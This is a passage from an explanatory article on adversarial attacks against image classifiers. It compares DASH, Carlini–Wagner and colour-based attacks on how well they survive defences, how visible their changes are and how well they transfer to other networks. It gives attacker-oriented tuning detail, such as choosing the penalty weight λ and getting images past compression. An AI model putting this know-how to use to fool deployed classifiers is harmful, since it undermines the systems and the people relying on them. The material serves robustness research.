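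DASH's main advantage was that it survived the defences more often. On the CIFAR-100 classifier, its average success rate was 99.8%, compared with 84.1% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. On ImageNet, the rates were 97.0% and 85.0%. Nafi and colleagues explain that the Carlini–Wagner loss stops once the image is misclassified, while their objective keeps lowering the source class's probability. The extra confidence helps the attack survive compression but makes the perturbation more visible by some measures.

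Optimising a metric does not guarantee the best score on it. When Nafi and colleagues replaced SSIM with LPIPS in the objective, the LPIPS distance got worse, rising from 0.0139 to 0.0155. One possible reason is that the two penalties differ in scale. For these images, 1 − SSIM is about 0.056, roughly four times the LPIPS distance, so switching to LPIPS at the same weight λ would make the penalty much weaker. An attacker who changes the visibility measure therefore has to choose λ again.

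### Distant targets and unseen models

Even with a visibility penalty, an attack must change an image more to reach a particular class than to cause any error. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the alternating colour attack needed a colour distance of 57 to reach a chosen class and 27 to cause any error. The corresponding figures for the Carlini–Wagner attack were 114 and 54.

Distant targets also make it harder to choose λ. If the attacker squares the colour difference in the green-patch example, as Carlini and Wagner do with their L2 distance, closing a margin gap of 6 requires a λ of at least 2.7, and a gap of 12 requires at least 5.4. At λ = 2.7, an attack on the more distant target would close only half the gap. On a real network, a λ high enough for every target can make attacks on nearby classes overshoot the closest solution and bring back visible artefacts.

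The conflict is sharper in transfer attacks, because the penalty pulls the image back toward the boundary and transfer usually requires going well beyond it. Zhao and colleagues tried high-confidence images from Inception-v3 on other networks, counting any misclassification as a success. With a required logit lead of 40, the rates were:

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 5.1% | 1.7% |
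| Weighted colour attack | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| Alternating colour attack | 7.2% | 2.4% |
| Iterated signed attack | 10.6% | 4.2% |

The colour attacks transferred better than the Carlini–Wagner attack, as Zhao and colleagues claim, but the gap on ResNet-152 is about six of the 767 images. All the rates are low, and they would presumably be lower if the other network had to output a chosen class. The required lead also raised the alternating attack's colour distance from 27 to 115.

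An attack can sometimes transfer better without lowering the similarity score. In an untargeted test between hardened CIFAR-100 classifiers, DASH images succeeded on 89.6% and 79.7% of attempts against two unseen models, while Carlini–Wagner images with the same SSIM succeeded on 51.4% and 56.5%. But with a different surrogate, DASH averaged 63.3%, slightly below AdvAD's 64.7%.

A targeted attacker could pair a visibility penalty with the logit loss, which has no stopping point. The penalty would then have to stop the attack, so λ would determine both how large the margin grew and how visible the change became.
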